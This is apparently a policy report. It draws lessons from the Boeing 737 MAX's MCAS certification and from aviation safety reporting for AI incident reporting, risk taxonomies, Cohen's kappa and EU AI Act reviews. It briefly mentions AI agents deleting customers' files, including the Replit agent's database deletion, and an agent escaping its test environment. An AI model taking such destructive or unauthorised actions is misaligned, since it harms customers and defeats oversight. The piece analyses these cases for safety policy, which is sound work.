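| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margin or slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 flight hours | 3,000 a year |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margin or more work for the crew, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | 30 a year |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million | 1 every 3 years |
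| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion | 1 every 330 years |

A catastrophic failure may happen at most once in 1 billion flight hours, and a major one at most once in 100,000. A manufacturer that moves a failure from catastrophic to major may therefore let it happen 10,000 times as often.

The move also removes a second protection, which applies to catastrophic failures but not to major ones. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is, so a system that could cause one needs some kind of backup. This principle, known as fail-safe design, was already in the 1988 FAA guidance that applied when Boeing developed the MAX.

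### What the software did

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). A sensor on the fuselage measured the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. If the angle was too steep while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

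Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. But if the sensor still showed a steep angle, MCAS acted again five seconds later. The aircraft had two of these sensors, one on each side, but MCAS used only one on any flight.

*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), summarises both crashes. On Lion Air flight 610 from Jakarta, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew fully countered all but the last few. All 189 people on board died.

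On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 from Addis Ababa, the sensors' readings differed by 59 degrees. The crew apparently used the cutout switches, which disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor, but the nose was still heavy and the pilots had to keep pulling back to stay level. The flight data suggest that somebody reconnected the motor about half a minute before the crash. MCAS then pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

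A different crew had survived the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told them to use the cutout switches, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The captain reported several warnings after landing but didn't mention the switches, so the next crew didn't learn what had worked.

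### Why Boeing rated the failure "major"

Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated when it shouldn't. For normal flight, it rated this failure as major. For a wider range of manoeuvres, it chose hazardous. The major rating depended on three expectations about pilots:

1. They would readily notice the problem, because the nose would drop, the control column would feel heavier and a wheel beside them would turn.
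2. They would immediately correct it with the column or the trim switches, without exceptional skill or strength.
3. If the movement continued, they would recognise a runaway stabiliser, a fault they had trained for, and use the cutout switches.

If pilots do all this, a false activation means extra work and a smaller safety margin, which is roughly the definition of a major failure. Boeing's assessment therefore didn't require a second sensor. The decision to allow one sensor assumed that pilots would react this way, even though relying on one sensor made their reaction more important.

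Boeing tested the rating in a simulator, but it moved the stabiliser directly instead of simulating a broken sensor. The test pilots therefore felt the nose drop without the other effects of a false reading, such as a violently shaking control column and warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB found that the crews on the two fatal flights and the earlier Lion Air flight all reacted differently, and none as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB's report was meant to examine the assumptions, and its chairman stressed that it did not analyse the pilots' actions (NTSB).

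Boeing also had a warning from its own tests. In November 2012, one test pilot dealt with a false activation in about four seconds, with help from a colleague. Another took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". An engineer then asked whether Boeing should raise the rating, in case some pilots were too slow. Boeing kept the rating at "hazardous" for those manoeuvres. It repeated the ten-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the House committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA, and no rule required Boeing to do so.

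Boeing's assumption about pilots came from FAA guidance, and the company used it for flight controls on all its models. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, later found no studies to support the FAA's figures for how quickly pilots recognise and react to a fault. So the FAA had written clear categories but allowed manufacturers to apply them using an untested assumption about pilots.

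That explains the rating better than simple greed does, though Boeing had less excuse than the guidance suggests. Its earlier version of MCAS, on a military tanker, used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and stopped when the pilot pulled back on the controls. In December 2015, a Boeing engineer asked whether the MAX version was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but the company still certified it with one sensor.

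### The more powerful version

In the original design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at low speed. On 30 March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a version that worked at lower speeds and could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees.

A few hours later, a senior Boeing pilot asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the flight manual. The FAA official who agreed didn't know about the new version of MCAS, and the House committee couldn't establish whether the Boeing pilot did.

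The NTSB reports that Boeing checked the rating again by having pilots try the stronger version in a simulator, and that the rating stayed the same. The House committee found that Boeing failed to re-evaluate the system or analyse the effects of single and combined failures after the change. The claim that Boeing failed to re-evaluate the system seems too strong, given the simulator check. The missing failure analysis is more serious, because the simulator check could keep the old rating without examining how a broken sensor would affect the crew.

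The documents Boeing gave the FAA were also out of date. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated its certification plans or its preliminary safety assessment to describe the low-speed role. Boeing replied that it had told the FAA and foreign regulators about the wider range "on numerous occasions", and that FAA staff had seen the new version during test flights. Both accounts could be true. If one official watches a test flight while another relies on an old document, the agency has received the information, but the official who needs it doesn't have it.

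After the Lion Air crash, the FAA's own draft review found gaps in what Boeing had provided but no breach of the rules. This reflects worse on the rules than on Boeing, because a manufacturer could apparently comply with them while the regulator misunderstood a system that could crash the aircraft.

### Boeing employees who acted for the FAA

US law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified people outside the agency, including a manufacturer's own employees. These employees check designs against FAA rules on the agency's behalf while the manufacturer pays their salaries. The FAA has delegated this work for more than 50 years, and it gave manufacturers more authority under a programme it set up in 2005.

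The case for delegation is practical. The FAA has limited staff, and the people who designed a flight-control system usually know more about it than a visiting inspector could learn in a few months. Aircraft have become more complex, and regulators in other countries delegate too. Without delegation, the FAA would have to hire many more specialists, probably from the companies it regulates, or take much longer to approve each aircraft.

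By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. It initially kept approval of two safety assessments that covered MCAS, but delegated approval of the first to Boeing in December 2016. In January 2017, it rejected a draft of the second because it needed corrections, and let Boeing approve the corrected version. The FAA certified the aircraft that March.

The FAA's representatives at Boeing could have supplied the detailed knowledge the agency lacked, but the House committee found several cases where they didn't pass on what they knew. At least four had seen the ten-second test result. The engineer who asked about the single sensor was also a representative, and raised concerns inside Boeing but not with the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences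 of reporting it.

According to a June 2013 document, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring a "greater certification and training impact". An FAA representative at Boeing agreed. Boeing objects, correctly, that the team decided to keep the name MCAS, but the plan was to use it internally. The description was technically accurate, but it made a new function on a commercial aircraft look routine. The joint review concluded that the FAA would probably have examined MCAS more closely if its staff had understood the details.

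Boeing had a strong financial reason to avoid extra training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required pilots to train in a simulator, and Southwest had ordered 200.

The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, which attributes the FAA's weak oversight to regulatory capture. Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The staff's conclusions are open to dispute, but the meeting notes and test results came from Boeing.

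By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the 2013 plan is good evidence that Boeing intended to limit scrutiny. The report also describes FAA managers overruling their own experts in Boeing's favour on the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. None of this shows that Boeing chose the "major" rating to save money, or that it wrote the severity classes to suit itself. Boeing most clearly influenced what the FAA examined and what information reached it.

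### What changed after the crashes

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command, including how it could fail. They must also disclose conditions they expect to be hazardous or catastrophic, which would probably have covered the ten-second result. For critical design features, the FAA has to check the assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates the safety assessment. The Act also lets the FAA decide which of a manufacturer's employees can represent it, and penalises managers who interfere with their work.

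The FAA still delegates work to Boeing. In 2025 it renewed Boeing's authority to do this work for three years from June. That September, it began letting Boeing issue final safety certificates for some newly built 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, in alternate weeks with FAA inspectors. The FAA had stopped Boeing from issuing these certificates in 2019 for the MAX and in 2022 for the 787. The certificates confirm that a finished aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly, so the change doesn't give Boeing more power to rate failures in a new design.

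The FAA's 2024 guidance implements part of the Act and is much stricter than the old assumption about pilots. If a rating depends on a crew's reaction, the manufacturer should check that the warning appears, that pilots will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act in time. It should also consult human-factors specialists, who study how people use machines, and consider what happens if nobody acts. The manufacturer may still assume the crew will succeed if the signs are recognisable and the workload isn't excessive. The FAA believes the probability of a crew's mistake cannot yet be calculated. The NTSB had asked for better tools to test such assumptions. Without them, two manufacturers could still judge the same failure differently.

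AI developers often count on human supervision in the same way. Suppose a developer rates the mistaken deletion of 400 customers' files as minor because a clerk has to approve every deletion. The developer may then decide that the agent doesn't need a recovery period in which the firm can restore deleted files, which leaves the clerk as the only protection, as the pilots were. A fair test would give the clerk a full day's requests, with other alerts arriving at the same time, and measure how many wrong deletions the clerk approves. The developer should also rate the deletion as though the clerk had approved it without looking, because that rating shows how much damage the clerk is there to prevent.

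## Safeguards against a list that is too narrow

The 2020 aviation reform required manufacturers to tell the FAA more about how their systems could fail. But a disclosure rule covers only the dangers its drafters thought of, and people who work with a product notice others. American aviation has had a system for reporting such dangers since 1976.

### Reports to a body that neither builds nor polices the product

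In October 1974 a United Airlines flight had a close call that the airline discussed only internally. Six weeks later TWA flight 514 crashed in similar circumstances, killing all 92 people on board. The FAA opened a reporting scheme the following May and received no reports in six months, according to AOPA, a pilots' association. The pilots' union told the FAA that such a scheme could work only if somebody else received the reports. The FAA accepted that its power to punish would put people off reporting and asked NASA to run the scheme instead, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. The FAA still pays for the scheme.

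According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the Aviation Safety Reporting System takes reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics and anyone else in aviation. Two analysts with experience in those jobs read each report within five working days and give it a first classification. They may telephone the reporter with questions. NASA then removes everything that identifies the reporter and destroys the original. In return for reporting, the FAA doesn't fine people or suspend their licences for breaking a rule, provided that the breach was accidental, involved no crime or accident, was their first in five years, and was reported within 10 days.

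NASA received about 400 reports a month through the system in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. After one alert that year, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots might miss in bad weather. The marking already met the official standard, so a check against existing rules would not have found the problem.

But NASA can't make anyone act on a report. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* found that the FAA had data on repeated close encounters between helicopters and aeroplanes there but failed to analyse it properly or act in time. The Washington Examiner reported that a witness told investigators managers "often discouraged filing reports because it made the facility look bad". The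 warnings were in several databases, not necessarily NASA's, but any reporting system could fail in the same way.

Funding is another limit. In an older article, InvestigateWest reported that NASA's funding had been flat since 1997 and that only 20% of reports were fully processed.

AI has the beginnings of a common report form but no equivalent of NASA's role in aviation safety reporting. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out a form for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. The form has 29 questions, narrowed down from 88, and seven are mandatory. Anyone may report, and the definition of an incident includes harm to property with no minimum amount, so the hypothetical deletion of 400 customers' files would qualify. But people who report get no immunity, and no country has to use the form.

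The legal duties in Europe and California have more force but cover far fewer events.

| | NASA's system | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Anyone in aviation, voluntarily | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Frontier developers; the public may report too |
| Who receives reports | NASA | National authorities or the EU's AI Office | Office of Emergency Services |
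| Can the recipient impose penalties? | No | Yes | No, but the Attorney General can sue |
| Deadline | 10 days, to qualify for immunity | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the most widespread cases | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |

The European deadlines come from the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, which formally took effect in August 2026. It applies to little so far because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the main rules for high-risk systems until at least December 2027. The same regulation sends some reports to the AI Office, mainly where one company makes both the general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it. The AI Office can also investigate and fine that company, the same arrangement that failed for the FAA in 1975. A legal duty should produce more reports than a voluntary scheme run by the same enforcer, but companies will still have reason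 to interpret "serious incident" narrowly.

The main objection to an AI version of NASA's system is legal liability. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026), the founder of the AI Incident Database explains that an honest internal account of a failure is what a claimant's lawyer would want to find. He advises governments to start by collecting security incidents, because companies and officials already agree on how to share those. This would be easier, but it would leave out accidents such as the customer deletion. The first years of official data would then have the same gap as the security practitioners' lists. McGregor also asks governments to label such data as security data, so that readers would at least know about the gap.

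Immunity for pilots who report mistakes is hard to copy for AI developers. Letting a pilot keep a licence deprives nobody of compensation, but immunity from lawsuits would let a developer keep money that might otherwise go to the firm that lost its files. A narrower protection would stop a claimant from using the report in court but let the claimant prove the same facts in other ways.

Some incident reports also can't safely be published, such as one explaining how an agent got out of its test environment. California's law, in the text Counsel Stack reproduces, exempts incident reports from public-records requests. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must instead publish a yearly summary without names or trade secrets. Legislators and the governor may see the reports, possibly with redactions, according to CalMatters (2025).

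Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a description of an incident may identify the company even if its name is removed. The office could promptly publish the category and the number of incidents, withhold technical details until the developer has fixed the fault, and let a reviewer with no stake in the company read everything. Outsiders would then know that a new kind of failure had occurred, even if they couldn't yet know how it happened.

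### A residual category that somebody has to review

Collecting reports doesn't help correct a list that is too narrow if unfamiliar failures are filed under "other" and then ignored. In the OECD's form, 13 of the 29 questions offer "other" as an answer, including four of the seven mandatory ones, but the form has no rule for handling those answers.

An agency could promise to review the reports it files as "other" and create a category for any failure that makes up at least 5% of all reports. Suppose it receives 400 reports in a year and files 60 as "other". Two reviewers read all 60 and find that 24 describe the same failure, in which an agent with valid permissions misread a date and acted on the wrong records. Those 24 are 6% of all reports, so the agency creates a category for misread dates, which gives test designers and insurers a name for the failure.

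A residual category can reveal a real gap, as one did in psychiatry. DSM-IV, published in 1994, named two main eating disorders, anorexia and bulimia, and put the rest under "eating disorder not otherwise specified". Christopher Fairburn and Kristin Bohn pointed out in 2005 that this residual category was the most common eating disorder diagnosis in outpatient clinics. In 2013, DSM-5 made binge-eating disorder, which doctors had been placing in that category, a separate diagnosis. The change took 19 years, partly because no rule limited how large the residual category could grow before somebody had to act.

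European law recently put AI agents themselves in a catch-all category. The July 2026 regulation lists codes for the kinds of AI system that outside testing bodies may apply to assess. "Agentic AI" comes under the last code, for "other emerging AI technologies not covered by other codes". This code classifies technology rather than risk, but knowing that a testing body is approved under it won't help a buyer much in judging whether that body knows how agents fail.

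A percentage rule has weaknesses that its authors should plan for:

- **Growth elsewhere.** If 400 extra reports of deepfake scams arrive, the 24 misread dates fall from 6% of reports to 3% and fail the test, although just as many people suffered from them. A minimum number, such as 20 reports, would prevent this.
- **Rare disasters.** One misread unit that kills 60 patients is a single report. The agency should review any death immediately, whatever the percentage.
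- **Duplicates.** All 24 reports might come from one badly designed product, which needs a recall more than a category.
- **Forced choices.** Staff can keep "other" small by pushing events into named categories that don't fit, as happened when Rao and colleagues sorted technical faults into DeepMind's six categories.

News coverage can also distort the shares when an agency relies on press reports. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) grouped such reports into 14 themes and found that some themes received a shrinking share of coverage.

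The extra work is modest, since two people have to read 60 reports. The more serious objection is that the list will grow until nobody can use it. Microsoft, for example, added seven categories in its second taxonomy and announced no removals. The 5% rule limits this growth, because no more than 20 categories can each contain 5% of the reports. A similar rule for old categories would also help. If a category stays below 2% for two years, for instance, the agency could merge it into a broader one, unless it covers rare but catastrophic events. Forms could still show a short list of broad headings, with the details underneath for specialists.

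### Two people sorting the same reports

The count of 24 misread dates depends on someone recognising them. Two people can test the sorting by classifying the same random sample of reports without seeing each other's answers.

Raw agreement makes the result look better than it is, because two people choosing at random would sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

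A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Suppose two people each sort 100 reports of deleted files by whether the agent made an error or the customer gave it too many permissions.

| | Second person: agent error | Second person: excessive permissions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First person: agent error** | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| **First person: excessive permissions** | 10 | 30 | 40 |
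| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The two people agree on 70 of the 100 reports, so observed agreement is 0.70. The first person chose "agent error" 60% of the time and the second 50%, so by chance both would choose it for 30% of reports (0.6 × 0.5). Both would choose "excessive permissions" for 20% (0.4 × 0.5). Chance agreement is therefore 0.50, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. The choice between these two categories decides whether the developer or the customer looks responsible, so a kappa this low should concern anyone who plans to base a contract or a fine on the figures.

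Kappa is especially useful when one category dominates. In another 100 reports, both people might label 90 as attacks and 2 as accidents, and disagree about the other 8, with each calling 4 of them accidents. They would agree 92% of the time, but chance agreement would be about 89%, so kappa would be only 0.29. They would agree on only 2 of the 10 reports that at least one of them called an accident. The 92% figure alone could therefore hide a poor definition of accidents.

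The American Psychiatric Association used this method before publishing DSM-5. Two clinicians separately interviewed the same patients, and Regier, Narrow and colleagues reported the results in 2013. The clinicians' agreement (kappa) was 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder but 0.28 for major depression, one of the most common diagnoses in the manual. The association kept the depression checklist largely as it was. The test had found a category that clinicians applied inconsistently, but nobody had agreed in advance what to do about a low score.

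An agency could decide beforehand that any category with a kappa below 0.6 needs a clearer definition before it can be used for fines. That threshold is a matter of judgement, and small samples make the measured kappa imprecise. If a sample of 100 reports gives a kappa of 0.40, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6. For an agency that receives 400 reports a year, sorting 100 of them twice means a quarter more reading.

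The main objection to kappa is that it measures consistency, not accuracy. Two security specialists might agree perfectly that an event was a prompt injection because neither considered anything else. Agreement would be harder to reach, but more convincing, if one sorter had worked for a developer and the other had handled customers' complaints. If they disagree mostly about who was at fault, the agency will know which definition to rewrite. A low kappa can also be a sign that a list has become too long, because people usually agree less often when choosing between many similar categories.

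### Paying people to take part

The choice of sorters is one example of a wider problem. People harmed by an agent's mistakes rarely have an employer who will pay them to sit on a committee for two years.

Since long before the AI Act, the European Union has funded European organisations that represent consumers, workers, environmental interests and small businesses in standards work. A 2012 regulation allows the Commission to pay them. ANEC, which represents consumers, and the European Trade Union Confederation both receive this funding. They may attend committees and comment on drafts, but only national standards bodies vote.

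The funding helps a few people take part, but the numbers remain far from equal. By Corporate Europe Observatory's count, civil society made up 9% of the committee writing the AI Act's standards. The European Commission's 2025 consultation on high-risk AI was also unbalanced, with 150 of its 547 replies coming from companies and only five from consumer organisations, according to the Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026).

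It is much less clear whether such groups change the outcome. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied more than 30 US federal rules and almost 1,700 comments, and found that agencies appeared to change their final rules to suit business commenters but not others. The study covered written comments rather than paid seats on committees, but it suggests that a right to comment may not achieve much without expertise, persistence and some power over the decision.

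The OECD's form shows how difficult it is to trace influence. Official advisers from trade unions, business and civil society contributed to it, and it lists workers and trade unions among those an incident may affect. But that list came from an earlier OECD framework, so this evidence doesn't show that the union advisers were responsible for it.

California's utilities regulator is more demanding. It pays consumer groups for taking part in its cases only if it finds that they made a substantial contribution to the decision. This creates a record of what each group changed, but a small group has to cover its own costs while it waits and may get nothing if the regulator rejects a good argument.

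Paying people to work on a list of agent risks need not cost much. Ten people paid €500 a day for two days a month would cost €120,000 a year. The group would also need a technical adviser, since a consumer advocate can recognise a bad outcome without knowing which part of an agent caused it.

The strongest objection is that paid groups have interests too. A union may want every loss of skills on the list, and a campaign group that depends on public money may avoid offending the body that pays it. Funding puts people with different interests in the same discussion, where each has a reason to question what the others leave out, but it doesn't make any of them neutral. The groups' funding should therefore be as public as a company's, and nobody should decide on a category that would bring them money. IARC has a similar rule, which lets specialists with conflicts of interest speak but not decide.

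Large organisations can still swamp an open consultation, even with these payments. An agency can reduce their advantage by answering arguments instead of counting replies. The Commission's review shows how counts can mislead, because it treated everyone who skipped the question about missing categories as satisfied with the existing lists. Just over 10% of respondents asked for more bans and about 20% asked for changes to the high-risk list, but nobody can tell how many of the others had considered the question.

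### Published reasons and fixed revision dates

An agency that has to explain each decision can't ignore an argument as easily. The AI Act requires the European Commission to check every year whether the Act's lists of banned practices and high-risk uses need changing, as set out on the Commission's page *Article 112*.

The first review, sent in May 2026, gives the Commission's reasons for turning down many of the suggestions it rejected. One EU country wanted to ban AI systems intended to create malware, and the Commission replied that other laws seemed to cover the danger. Another asked whether therapy chatbots should count as high-risk. The Commission said that most would fit none of the Act's existing uses, and promised to monitor them. It declined to add self-taught learning systems partly because it had found no incidents involving them.

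When the Commission publishes its reasons, outsiders can find the weak ones. For example, its argument about learning systems relied mainly on incidents reported in the media, and journalists are unlikely to write about a pupil who slowly learns the wrong method from an AI tutor. Someone who runs a school could now answer that point with evidence, which would be impossible if the Commission had left the list unchanged without giving reasons.

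After going through 3,791 incidents, the review's staff also concluded that the Act's bans did not cover AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. The July 2026 regulation banned both, and the bans took effect on 2 December. The review probably wasn't the main cause, since the European Parliament received it less than four weeks before approving the text. But the published finding made it harder to argue that existing law was enough.

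Fixed review dates don't guarantee recent evidence. The Commission looked at incidents up to May 2025, so its newest evidence was a year old when its report appeared. The Replit agent deleted its customer's database two months after the cut-off, too late to be included. Agents also improve so quickly that a yearly review may describe products that nobody uses any more.

A review can also be too limited in scope. Each year, the Commission may add a high-risk use only if it falls within eight existing areas, such as employment or law enforcement, and is at least as dangerous as the uses already listed. An agent that deletes a shop's customer files fits none of those areas. The Commission doesn't have to consider new areas until August 2028. Scheduled reviews of a list of agent risks should therefore be able to change the areas it covers as well as its entries.

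Writing reasons takes time, and companies can use a slow process to delay a category they dislike. The agency could move faster if it were allowed to add a provisional category within weeks, with a one-page explanation and a one-year expiry. Firms would have to report events under it, but nobody could be fined under it until the next full review confirmed it. If a provisional category for misread dates turned out to reflect a fault in one product, it would lapse. If reports kept coming from different developers, the agency would have a year of evidence for making the category permanent, and a company that objected would have to explain why that evidence was wrong.
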